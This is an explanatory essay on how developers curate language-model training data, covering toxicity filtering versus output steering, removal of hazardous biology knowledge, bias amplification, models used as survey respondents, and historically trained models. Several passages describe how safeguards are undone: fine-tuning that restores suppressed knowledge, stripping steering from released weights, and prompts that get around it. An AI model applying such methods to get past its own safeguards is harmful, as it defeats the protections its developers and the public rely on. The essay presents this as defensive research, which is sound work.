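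A cutoff is also a weak guide to when most of the text was written. TypewriterLM's cutoff is 1913, but its text comes mainly from the nineteenth century, so the model is a poor stand-in for the writers of 1913. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, in the history newsletter Res Obscura, calls talkie, whose text runs to 1930, a "mid-Atlantic ghost of 19th century print culture". Liu's model is less familiar with events from the 1820s onwards, well before its nominal limit, because the court records in its corpus end in 1820 and officials did not compile the next set until 1856.

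Where catalogues list most of what publishers printed, researchers can use them to give more weight to neglected regions, decades or kinds of book. Göttlich and colleagues hope to use models trained on old text to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs into the past. Printed books are a narrow source for that, because most people never published anything.

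## Whether to remove unwanted text or keep it and control the output

A company that trains a chatbot on forum comments doesn't want it to abuse customers, however common abuse is on the forum. The company could delete the abusive comments before training, or it could train on everything and control the output, for example by training the model further, altering its internal signals as it runs, or checking each reply before a customer sees it. Both sides of the 2021 dispute could accept that such a chatbot should be politer than its corpus, but they disagreed about whether to change the corpus or control the output.

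With an ideal model, the choice would make no difference. In the forum where a tenth of the comments are hostile, filtering the corpus brought an ideal model's share of hostile comments down to 2.3 per cent. Suppose the company instead trains on the whole forum, runs the same filter on the model's output, and generates a new comment whenever the filter rejects one. Again, 2.3 per cent of the comments customers see will be hostile.

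A model trained on filtered text may still learn to produce abuse from the text that remains, and a model trained on all the text may be better at recognising abuse. An output filter is also easier to undo, because someone can switch it off, whereas restoring deleted text means training the model again.

### The arguments of 2021

Bender and colleagues wanted developers to intervene early because readers take fluent sentences as if a person meant them, so a stereotype in the output can hurt or persuade them. Some of the output also ends up in the training text of later models. A check for offensive words would miss much of the harmful text, such as a passage that calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum". The harm is even harder to see when a model sorts texts instead of writing them, as when a company uses one to rank job applications, because there is no offensive sentence to block.

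These are better arguments for choosing sources carefully than for deleting offensive pages. A word list is as likely to miss "tantrum" when it filters a corpus as when it filters a model's replies, and, like C4's list, it can remove minority communities' own pages. Bender and colleagues therefore wanted developers to seek out text by people who are underrepresented on the web, such as older people's blogs about age discrimination, which training corpora are likely to miss.

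Goldberg doubted that the solution belonged in the language model. He preferred to handle unwanted language case by case in the larger application, so that a novelist and a bank, for instance, could use the same model under different rules. According to Rogers, Jacob Buckman similarly proposed using hate speech and slurs to build a representation of unwanted text, then using it to catch such text in the output. Schick and colleagues proposed a method that uses what a model has learned to detect and reduce biases in the text it generates.

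All these proposals need something that can recognize abuse, but it doesn't have to be the model that writes the replies. A company could train its chatbot on filtered text and a separate detector on the abuse the company removed. Only a method like that of Schick and colleagues, in which one model writes the replies and detects the abuse, requires the chatbot to have learned about abuse.

Rogers considered it an empirical question which approach works better, and thought the two would probably complement each other. She added that output control still requires work on data, because testing it involves defining what is unwanted, collecting test examples, and making sure they don't overlap with the training text.

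### Removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of removal in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4, starting from a copy that had not been filtered with the word list. They scored each document with Perspective, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups, and removed those above a chosen score. They also tried the original word list and a reversed filter that removed the least toxic documents.

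They then measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, and how well it identified toxic text after further training on labelled examples. The changes below are relative to the model trained on the full corpus.

| Documents removed | Corpus kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
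| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Containing a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at detecting toxic text, as Goldberg had predicted. The loss in detection averaged 5.2 per cent but varied widely between tests. On ToxiGen, a collection of subtle machine-written hate speech, the score barely changed, from 91.1 to 90.2. On the hardest test, which used examples people had written to fool detectors, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. This loss would be acceptable to a company that needs only a polite chatbot, but not to one that moderates a forum. Longpre and colleagues advised developers of detectors to use the reversed filter, which gave the best results on every detection test.

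The strictest filter also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity by an average of 2.7 per cent. Longpre and colleagues note that this may simply be because the model had less text to learn from. Training a model on a random 61 per cent of the corpus would have shown whether that was the cause. The study's design also explains part of the reduction in toxic output, because the study used Perspective both to select documents for removal and to score the output. Any abuse that Perspective doesn't detect would have stayed in the corpus and been missed again when the output was scored.

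Filtering for "quality" made the models produce more toxic text, though it improved most of their other scores. Longpre and colleagues found that books, which their quality classifier rated highly, contained more profanity and sexual content than most other sources.

### Adding toxic text and steering the model

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output without then trying to control it, but nearly every chatbot goes through further training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether training on toxic text makes a model's output easier to control afterwards. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0 to 25 per cent of the training text, in steps of 5 points.

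Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. It represents text as a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space those numbers describe. To steer the model, a developer shifts its numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. If v is a step of length one in the toxic direction and u is a step of length one in the direction of another concept, a shift of size a along v also moves the text by

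a(v · u)

along u. If v · u is 0.8, pushing toxicity down by 10 units pushes the other concept down by 8, and the model's writing suffers. Li and colleagues call a concept's largest overlap with any other, ignoring the sign, its entanglement.

In a toy model that had four dimensions to represent 12 artificial sequences, sequences that were rare in training were more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. A corpus with little abuse could similarly leave a model with a representation of toxicity that is entangled with other concepts. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read the model's internal signals recognised toxic text better after the model was trained with 4chan data. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but the classifiers became very accurate on more parts of the network, and steering uses those parts.

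The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of 3,000 prompts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
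| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it was much less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. The advantage is less clear for stronger steering. The 4chan model with medium steering had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering (2.85 against 2.88), and was far less toxic on the first set of prompts but slightly more toxic on the second. The lowest toxicity scores came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubled perplexity on ordinary text, from 13.7 to 25.3.

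Few companies steer their models this way, so the results for ordinary further training matter more. Li and colleagues also trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the clean model scored 38.9 and 29.7 on the two sets of prompts, and the 10 per cent model scored 27.5 and 13.0, with hardly any difference in loss. When they trained on good answers alone, the 4chan text helped only slightly. Above 10 to 15 per cent 4chan text, the benefits began to shrink under every method.

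The models trained on 4chan data were also trained on more text in total, and all the extra text was forum conversation. The experiment did not include a model trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the abuse itself. It does show that a developer can't judge a corpus by the toxicity of the base model alone.

The result also depends on who controls the model. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can remove the steering. The 4chan model would then be more toxic than one trained on clean text. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers doesn't have this problem, although its users can still try to get around the steering with their prompts.

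### Removing hazardous knowledge

The strongest experiment in favour of removal was also motivated by released weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on such topics. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. A stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main corpus. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

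The researchers tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, which scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

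Methods that suppress knowledge after training worked about as well as filtering at first but were much easier to undo. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps of further training restored the suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the best of these methods, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology.

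That attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good text would be harder, since experts spent over $200,000 building the collection used in the attack and its tests. But the filtered models could also use hazardous information given to them, and they answered well when the researchers supplied a summary of the relevant research paper with each question. A search tool could therefore make up for some of what a filtered model never learned. Combining filtering with suppression of the knowledge after training helped against supplied information, but no defence withstood both further training and supplied text together.

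O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave the knowledge out of the model and give approved researchers access to a database that the model can read. It would then remove text from the corpus and still decide case by case who may use the information, which is close to what Goldberg wanted.

The results probably understate how much legitimate users lose. The test of harmless biology covered school and college courses but left out virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. The results don't show how much less useful the model would be to a virology student.

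### Attitudes, facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success seemed to contradict the work on toxicity. They discuss the study by Li and colleagues and another by Maini and colleagues, which found that models trained on data filtered to remove harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

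They explain this by distinguishing tendencies from knowledge. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise information, so a model can do either without having read many examples. A technical fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, and a model that never saw those documents can't easily work it out from the rest. Misra and Mahowald's models could still judge "a beautiful five days" fairly well from related phrases alone. A model could probably learn contempt in a similar way, from mild remarks throughout the corpus that no filter would catch, but the corpus has no similar clues to the result of a particular laboratory experiment.

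If this explanation is right, a developer should remove unwanted facts but keep some examples of an unwanted attitude, so that the model represents the attitude clearly enough for it to be suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. The studies behind it used different tests and models of different sizes. A proper comparison would filter the two kinds of text separately for the same model.

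A recent case suggests that skills fall somewhere in between. In October 2026, amid what AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes as growing fears of AI-powered hacking, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first removed hacking material from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which means it failed twice as many tasks, but it still did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33 per cent.

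The new model had gained 57.5 points over the old one, and 48 of those points remained after the removal. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in their later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material only from that later stage, and the model kept whatever its base had learned about hacking. Much of the ability may also come from general programming skill, since someone who understands a program well can often find its flaws. No filter could remove that skill without making the model useless for the coding work Moonshot advertises.

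The test score also doesn't show how well the removal withstands tampering. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long attacks because they had never learned the material. If Kimi's base model did learn it, modest further training might restore the missing 9.5 points.

### Who decides what is unwanted

All of these methods require someone to decide what counts as unwanted. Perspective learned to score text from people's ratings of online comments, so it reflects those people's values. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that it gives higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mention marginalised groups. They also cite a finding that men and women differ considerably over what counts as sexual harassment online, so a single threshold will match only some people's judgments. Rogers notes that people discriminate by skin tone in both India and the United States, but that skin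 tone is a proxy for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. A filter designed around American categories could easily miss insults about caste.

Goldberg raised this question as an objection to Bender and colleagues, but it also applies to output control. Li and colleagues needed people's judgements of what is toxic to find the steering direction, and they used Perspective to decide whether the steering had worked. Controlling the output makes the decision easier to change, since a company can adjust a threshold for India without training a new model. It also lets different applications follow different rules, if the company allows it.

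Rogers called the objection "an entirely valid point", but said it applied to imposing one set of values on everyone, not to curation itself. She saw a real danger of that in widely used commercial systems whose makers don't disclose their choices about data. She proposed documenting those choices so that users could see whom a system represents and press for changes. She hoped that developers would then compete to serve particular communities well.

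That remedy requires companies to disclose how they filter their data, which they have mostly not done. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Developers have some reason for secrecy when the text contains hazardous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but held back their filtered data as a precaution. That reason doesn't apply to a company that removes insults or political opinions, because publishing its criteria would not help anyone build a weapon.

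## Whether a model reproduces the proportions of its corpus

A researcher who doesn't curate a representative corpus can still lose its proportions if she studies it by questioning a model trained on it. An ideal model would reproduce those proportions, because training pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Real models depart from those frequencies during training and again when they generate text.

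### From the corpus to the reply

Some of the loss comes from limited data. Suppose a tenth of what people write about a small town is hostile, but the corpus has only ten comments about it. There is a 35 per cent chance that all ten are friendly, in which case the model has to estimate the hostile rate from comments about other places. Limited capacity can also make a model average over different sources. If a small model can't distinguish two equally busy boards, one with 2 per cent hostile comments and one with 18 per cent, its best prediction is 10 per cent for both. That is the correct rate for the forum as a whole, but the model doesn't reproduce the difference between the boards.

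More is lost when the model writes. It picks each word at random according to its probabilities, but developers usually adjust these first with a setting called temperature. If the model gives word i the probability pᵢ, a temperature of T changes it to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If "The food was" has two possible continuations, "delicious" at 70 per cent and "bland" at 30 per cent, the squares are 0.49 and 0.09, so the model writes "delicious" 84 per cent of the time and "bland" 16 per cent. At temperatures close to zero, it almost always writes "delicious".

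A low temperature can favour a minority view if the people who hold it express it in fewer ways than the majority do. Suppose 60 per cent of diners liked the food but used six different words, each with a probability of 10 per cent, while the other 40 per cent all wrote "bland". At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "bland" rises to 73 per cent. Another common setting keeps only the most likely words whose probabilities together reach 90 per cent. If three one-word answers have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, this setting removes the third.

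A researcher who runs the model herself can set the temperature to 1 and switch off such cut-offs. Instruction tuning is harder to undo. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a tuned model had to draw one of two outcomes at random, with a 70/30 split. It gave the same answer in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70 and 30 per cent.

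The wording of the prompt matters because a model continues the text it is given. If a researcher prompts it with "A spokesman said that immigrants", she gets a continuation typical of news reports, even if she wanted to know how a forum's members talk.

### Bias amplification

Researchers found models exaggerating the proportions of their training data before chatbots were common. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a system to identify the activity in a photograph and whether a man or a woman was doing it. Women were about 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training photographs, but 84 per cent in the system's descriptions of new ones. For each activity, they measured how much the share of the sex more common in training grew in the predictions, and called this growth bias amplification.

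The amplification averaged 5 percentage points over 212 activities, although more than half of them showed none. It averaged 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up at least 70 per cent of the training examples. Much of this probably happened because the system gave the single most likely description of each photograph. When a picture left the cook's sex unclear, it tended to answer "woman", much as a model at a temperature of zero always writes "delicious". When Zhao and colleagues required the predictions as a whole to stay close to the training proportions, the amplification fell by 40.5 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

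Some measured amplification may come from an unfair comparison between prompts and training captions. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) initially found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, exaggerated the link between sex and occupation by 12.57 per cent on average. But people who write captions often mention sex when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", and the test prompts left it out. A fairer test would compare images generated from the prompt "mechanic" with training images whose captions also say "mechanic" without mentioning sex. Those training images probably show fewer women than pictures of mechanics in general.

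For language models, such comparisons require access to the training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares OLMo 7B with its training text, which the model's makers published. The researchers sampled documents mentioning each of 220 occupations and counted words such as "he" and "her" in the same sentences. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words. On average, occupations were 25 percentage points from an equal split, or about 75 to 25, usually in favour of men. In texts written by the base model, the average distance was 35 points, or about 85 to 15.

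The way the texts were counted may account for part of that increase. Thaler and colleagues kept a generated text only if all its gendered words referred to one sex. If every text had two such words, each with an independent 75 per cent chance of being male, 90 per cent of the texts they kept would be male. Most gendered words in a story refer to the same person, so the real distortion is smaller, but it would still make the model look more biased than its corpus.

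The tuned versions of OLMo moved in the opposite direction, and one over-represented women in most occupations. Temperature and other sampling settings made little difference, but the study did not test temperatures below 0.7.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through three stages of tuning. At each stage they asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's sex. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had made half the characters in an occupation women, the final model would make about 76 per cent of them women.

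The proportions in the tuning text do not explain this. The example replies used in the first stage had only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. The differences between occupations were preserved better than the overall share of women, since carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Mentioning a university degree in the request doubled the odds of a female character, and raising the temperature lowered them.

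Gadhia and colleagues compared the stories with American labour statistics, but a model can match such statistics without matching its corpus. According to *FinGPT* (2023), a Finnish model completed sentences such as "The name of the [occupation] was" with men's and women's names in roughly the proportions of Finland's workforce. This suggests that the model's picture of that workforce is fairly accurate, but it doesn't show that the model preserved the proportions of its training text, which could easily have differed from the workforce's. Women were scarcer in OLMo's corpus, for example, than in the American workforce.

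### Models as survey respondents

If a model did preserve people's opinions in the right proportions, researchers could survey it instead of them. Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed this in *Out of One, Many* (2022), published in a journal the following year, and called it silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of people from different groups and had it answer as each of them. The estimated share of people who give answer a is then

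Σ s(g) × P(a | g),

where s(g) is the real share of group g in the population and P(a | g) is how often the model gives that answer as a member of the group. Like the weighting of a stratified sample, this corrects for groups that wrote too much or too little, but not for unrepresentative writers within a group.

Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for a model's ability to reproduce the attitudes of many groups, and found good evidence of it in comparisons with American surveys. Critics soon objected that the generated answers lost variety. Underwood and colleagues cite James Bisbee and colleagues, who found that generated answers under-represent minority opinions. They also cite Julien Boelaert and colleagues, who argue that developers' training methods create "machine biases" that misrepresent human diversity. An accurate average can hide this loss, because a population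 split evenly between strong support and strong opposition has the same average as one in which everyone is indifferent.

The best recent results come from market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method, developed by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model gives its opinion of a product in its own words and software converts the reply to a rating. In 57 surveys with 9,300 human answers, the method ranked product ideas by purchase intent with about 90 per cent of the reliability that people show when asked twice. The distributions of ratings were also realistic.

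Models reproduce proportions less accurately on other subjects. In the European Social Survey, naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the result varied greatly from question to question. A review of 25 studies found mixed evidence. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of producing samples with GPT-5.4. The faster one was at least as good, but both differed meaningfully from the human sample.

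*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the many choices researchers make: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much detail the prompt includes about each person, and the method of sampling answers to the survey's scales. Someone who tries many combinations and reports the one that best fits a known survey has little reason to expect the same fit on a new question.

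### Answering as people and estimating what they think

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they gave models two different tasks. In one, a model answers many times as an individual and the researcher adds up the answers. In the other, the model estimates what percentage of people chose each answer. They compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economics questions from an American survey. The table gives the average percentage of answers that would have to change for a model's distribution to match the real one.

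| Model | Answering as people, base | Answering as people, tuned | Estimating, base | Estimating, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Base models were much better than tuned models at answering as people. Tuned models repeated themselves, even at a temperature of 1.5, but were usually better at estimating. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger commercial model, was the best at estimating, at 14.2 per cent.

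Despite their advantage, the base models had almost the same error as a guess that people chose all four answers equally often, which gives 27.1 per cent. They clearly beat that guess on a second measure, which penalises an error less if it falls on a neighbouring answer, so they usually got the general direction right. Some of the apparent error may also be real change in opinion, because the survey dates from 2019 and the models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025.

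Base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. A social scientist using a tuned model would therefore conclude that the country is far more divided than it is.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared two ways of using models to predict answers to the World Values Survey in 66 countries and regions. When models estimated the percentage of people who would give each answer, their estimates were slightly more evenly spread than people's real answers. The probabilities the models gave to their own possible answers were far too concentrated. On average, the two methods disagreed about the most popular answer to 37 per cent of the questions.

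A model can score well on a country by spreading its estimates evenly, without having learned anything about that country. When Liu and colleagues compared one model's estimates with every country's answers, without telling it which country to consider, Mongolia was the second-closest match. The model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly. A fair test should therefore report the score of an evenly spread guess, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did.

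### Chronologic

Nobody can survey the people of 1880, so a historical model has to be tested another way. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions built from 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and fiction. Most of the questions have a real answer from the period. In 359, the model has to fill a gap in a text, and in 273 it has to write a new passage or a line of dialogue. The other 234 test knowledge, inference and whether the model declines to answer questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. Each question specifies a context, such as an Indian historian writing in 1922.

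The test scores models in two ways. Likelihood scoring measures the probability a model assigns to the genuine answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, another model compares the content with genuine answers, and separate classifiers judge the style. The percentages below are for content.

| Model | Likelihood, gaps | Likelihood, passages | Free, gaps | Free, passages |
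|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Talkie, tuned | 37.4 | 23.8 | 6.3 | 32.9 |
| Talkie's design, trained on modern web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 |

Talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, scored highest on likelihood. Its modern counterpart has the same architecture and training budget, so the difference between them comes from their training text. Further training on period text also helped a small modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose score on gaps rose from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent. But even Talkie's probabilities are poor. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would score roughly 12.5 to 25 per cent, and Talkie scored only 24.9 per cent on passages.

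Commercial models led in free generation by a wide margin. Newer ones have also learned to imitate period style, which GPT-4o could not do. The classifier dated GPT-4o's answers 79 years too late on average, and GPT-6 Astra's only four years too late. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong historical context, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, so the model was using the context.

One plausible reply from a model doesn't show how common that reply would have been, which a historian of manners might need to know. Underwood and colleagues imagine taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country and genre given in the prompt. They conclude that no model is yet good enough for such a study, which could only be done with likelihoods.

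The commercial models also caricature the past. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women are too pious. As with the doubled differences between groups in the American survey, a tuned model exaggerates what sets people apart, whether from the present-day reader or from each other.

### A voice from 1930

Talkie's fluency makes it tempting to interview the model as if it were someone from its period. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before the conversation, participants on average thought that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered theirs only from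 5.54 to 5.39.

That is evidence about people living now. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating such a model as a person sampled from a historical population, because many people never wrote, published or had their texts preserved. They call the model "a generative extension of what was written and preserved".

The experiment's comparison with old polls supports the warning. Eight of its 12 judgements came from Gallup questions first asked between 1936 and 1969, and Talkie's answers matched the majority's on five. Coin tosses would match at least five 36 per cent of the time. The polls are also later than Talkie's training text, so even closer agreement could not establish that the model reproduces the proportions of its corpus.

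The answers in the experiment also depended heavily on the prompt. Talkie's completions of "For a woman to end a pregnancy" were about childbirth until the researchers added "deliberately". When a sentence continued with "because", the model repeated its verdict as the reason, but using "The reason is that" instead fixed this. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two choices.

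The researchers drew 26 answers from Talkie for each question and showed participants one. On both euthanasia and spanking children, some of Talkie's answers were in favor and others were against. Showing a single answer suits an experiment on how people react to a model, but anyone studying Talkie's opinions would need all 26.

### Counting and checking

A researcher who has the corpus and can recognise the feature she wants in a text should count it there. Counting avoids every loss described above, and lets her calculate a margin of error and look up the passages behind a figure. For example, she has no reason to train a model to find out how often a forum's members use a slur.

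Features that take interpretation are harder to count. A model can classify the texts one at a time, so that the result is still based on the corpus's own proportions, but its errors can be mistaken for facts about the past. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, had language models read weather reports in German archives and rate each month's temperature from −3 to +3. They compared the ratings with an index compiled by climate historians. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the index, the same as a simple method based on word frequencies, but their average error was 1.72 points, compared with 0.90 for the simple method.

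All six language models in the study also rated later reports as too warm compared with earlier ones, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Creanga and Dinu tried removing the dates from the reports for four of the models, but this barely changed the drift. They suspect that the ratings of old texts reflect a present-day expectation of warming. The drift explains only 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in the errors, but a historian comparing averages across five centuries could mistake it for a change in the climate. The word-frequency method had the advantage of learning from 4,022 rated reports. Giving Gemini three similar examples raised its correlation to 0.41, although its average error was still 1.44.

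A researcher can check whether a model has kept its corpus's proportions by setting some texts aside before training, generating new ones from the base model at a temperature of 1, and measuring the same feature in both sets, preferably with readers who don't know which is which. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 held-out comments are hostile, but only 6 per cent of 1,000 generated ones are. Chance differences between two such samples are typically about 1.3 points, so a four-point gap is good evidence that the model produces too few hostile comments. She should repeat the comparison for each board and year she wants to discuss, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate.

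Held-out text can only show that the model matches the corpus. To support a claim about what people think, a researcher also needs a survey, ideally one published after the model's training cutoff so that the model can't have memorised the results. She should compare the model's full distribution of answers, and the gaps between groups, with the survey's. She should also check whether the model predicts the results better than last year's poll does, or better than assuming every answer is equally common.

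Whenever she can check an answer this way, she already has a better source than the model. A model is therefore most useful for questions that the corpus is too thin to answer by counting, such as how a piece of advice would have sounded in a genre and decade from which few books survive. She can't check those answers, but she can test the model on similar questions about better documented genres and decades, and if it gets those wrong, she has no reason to trust it on the questions she can't check.
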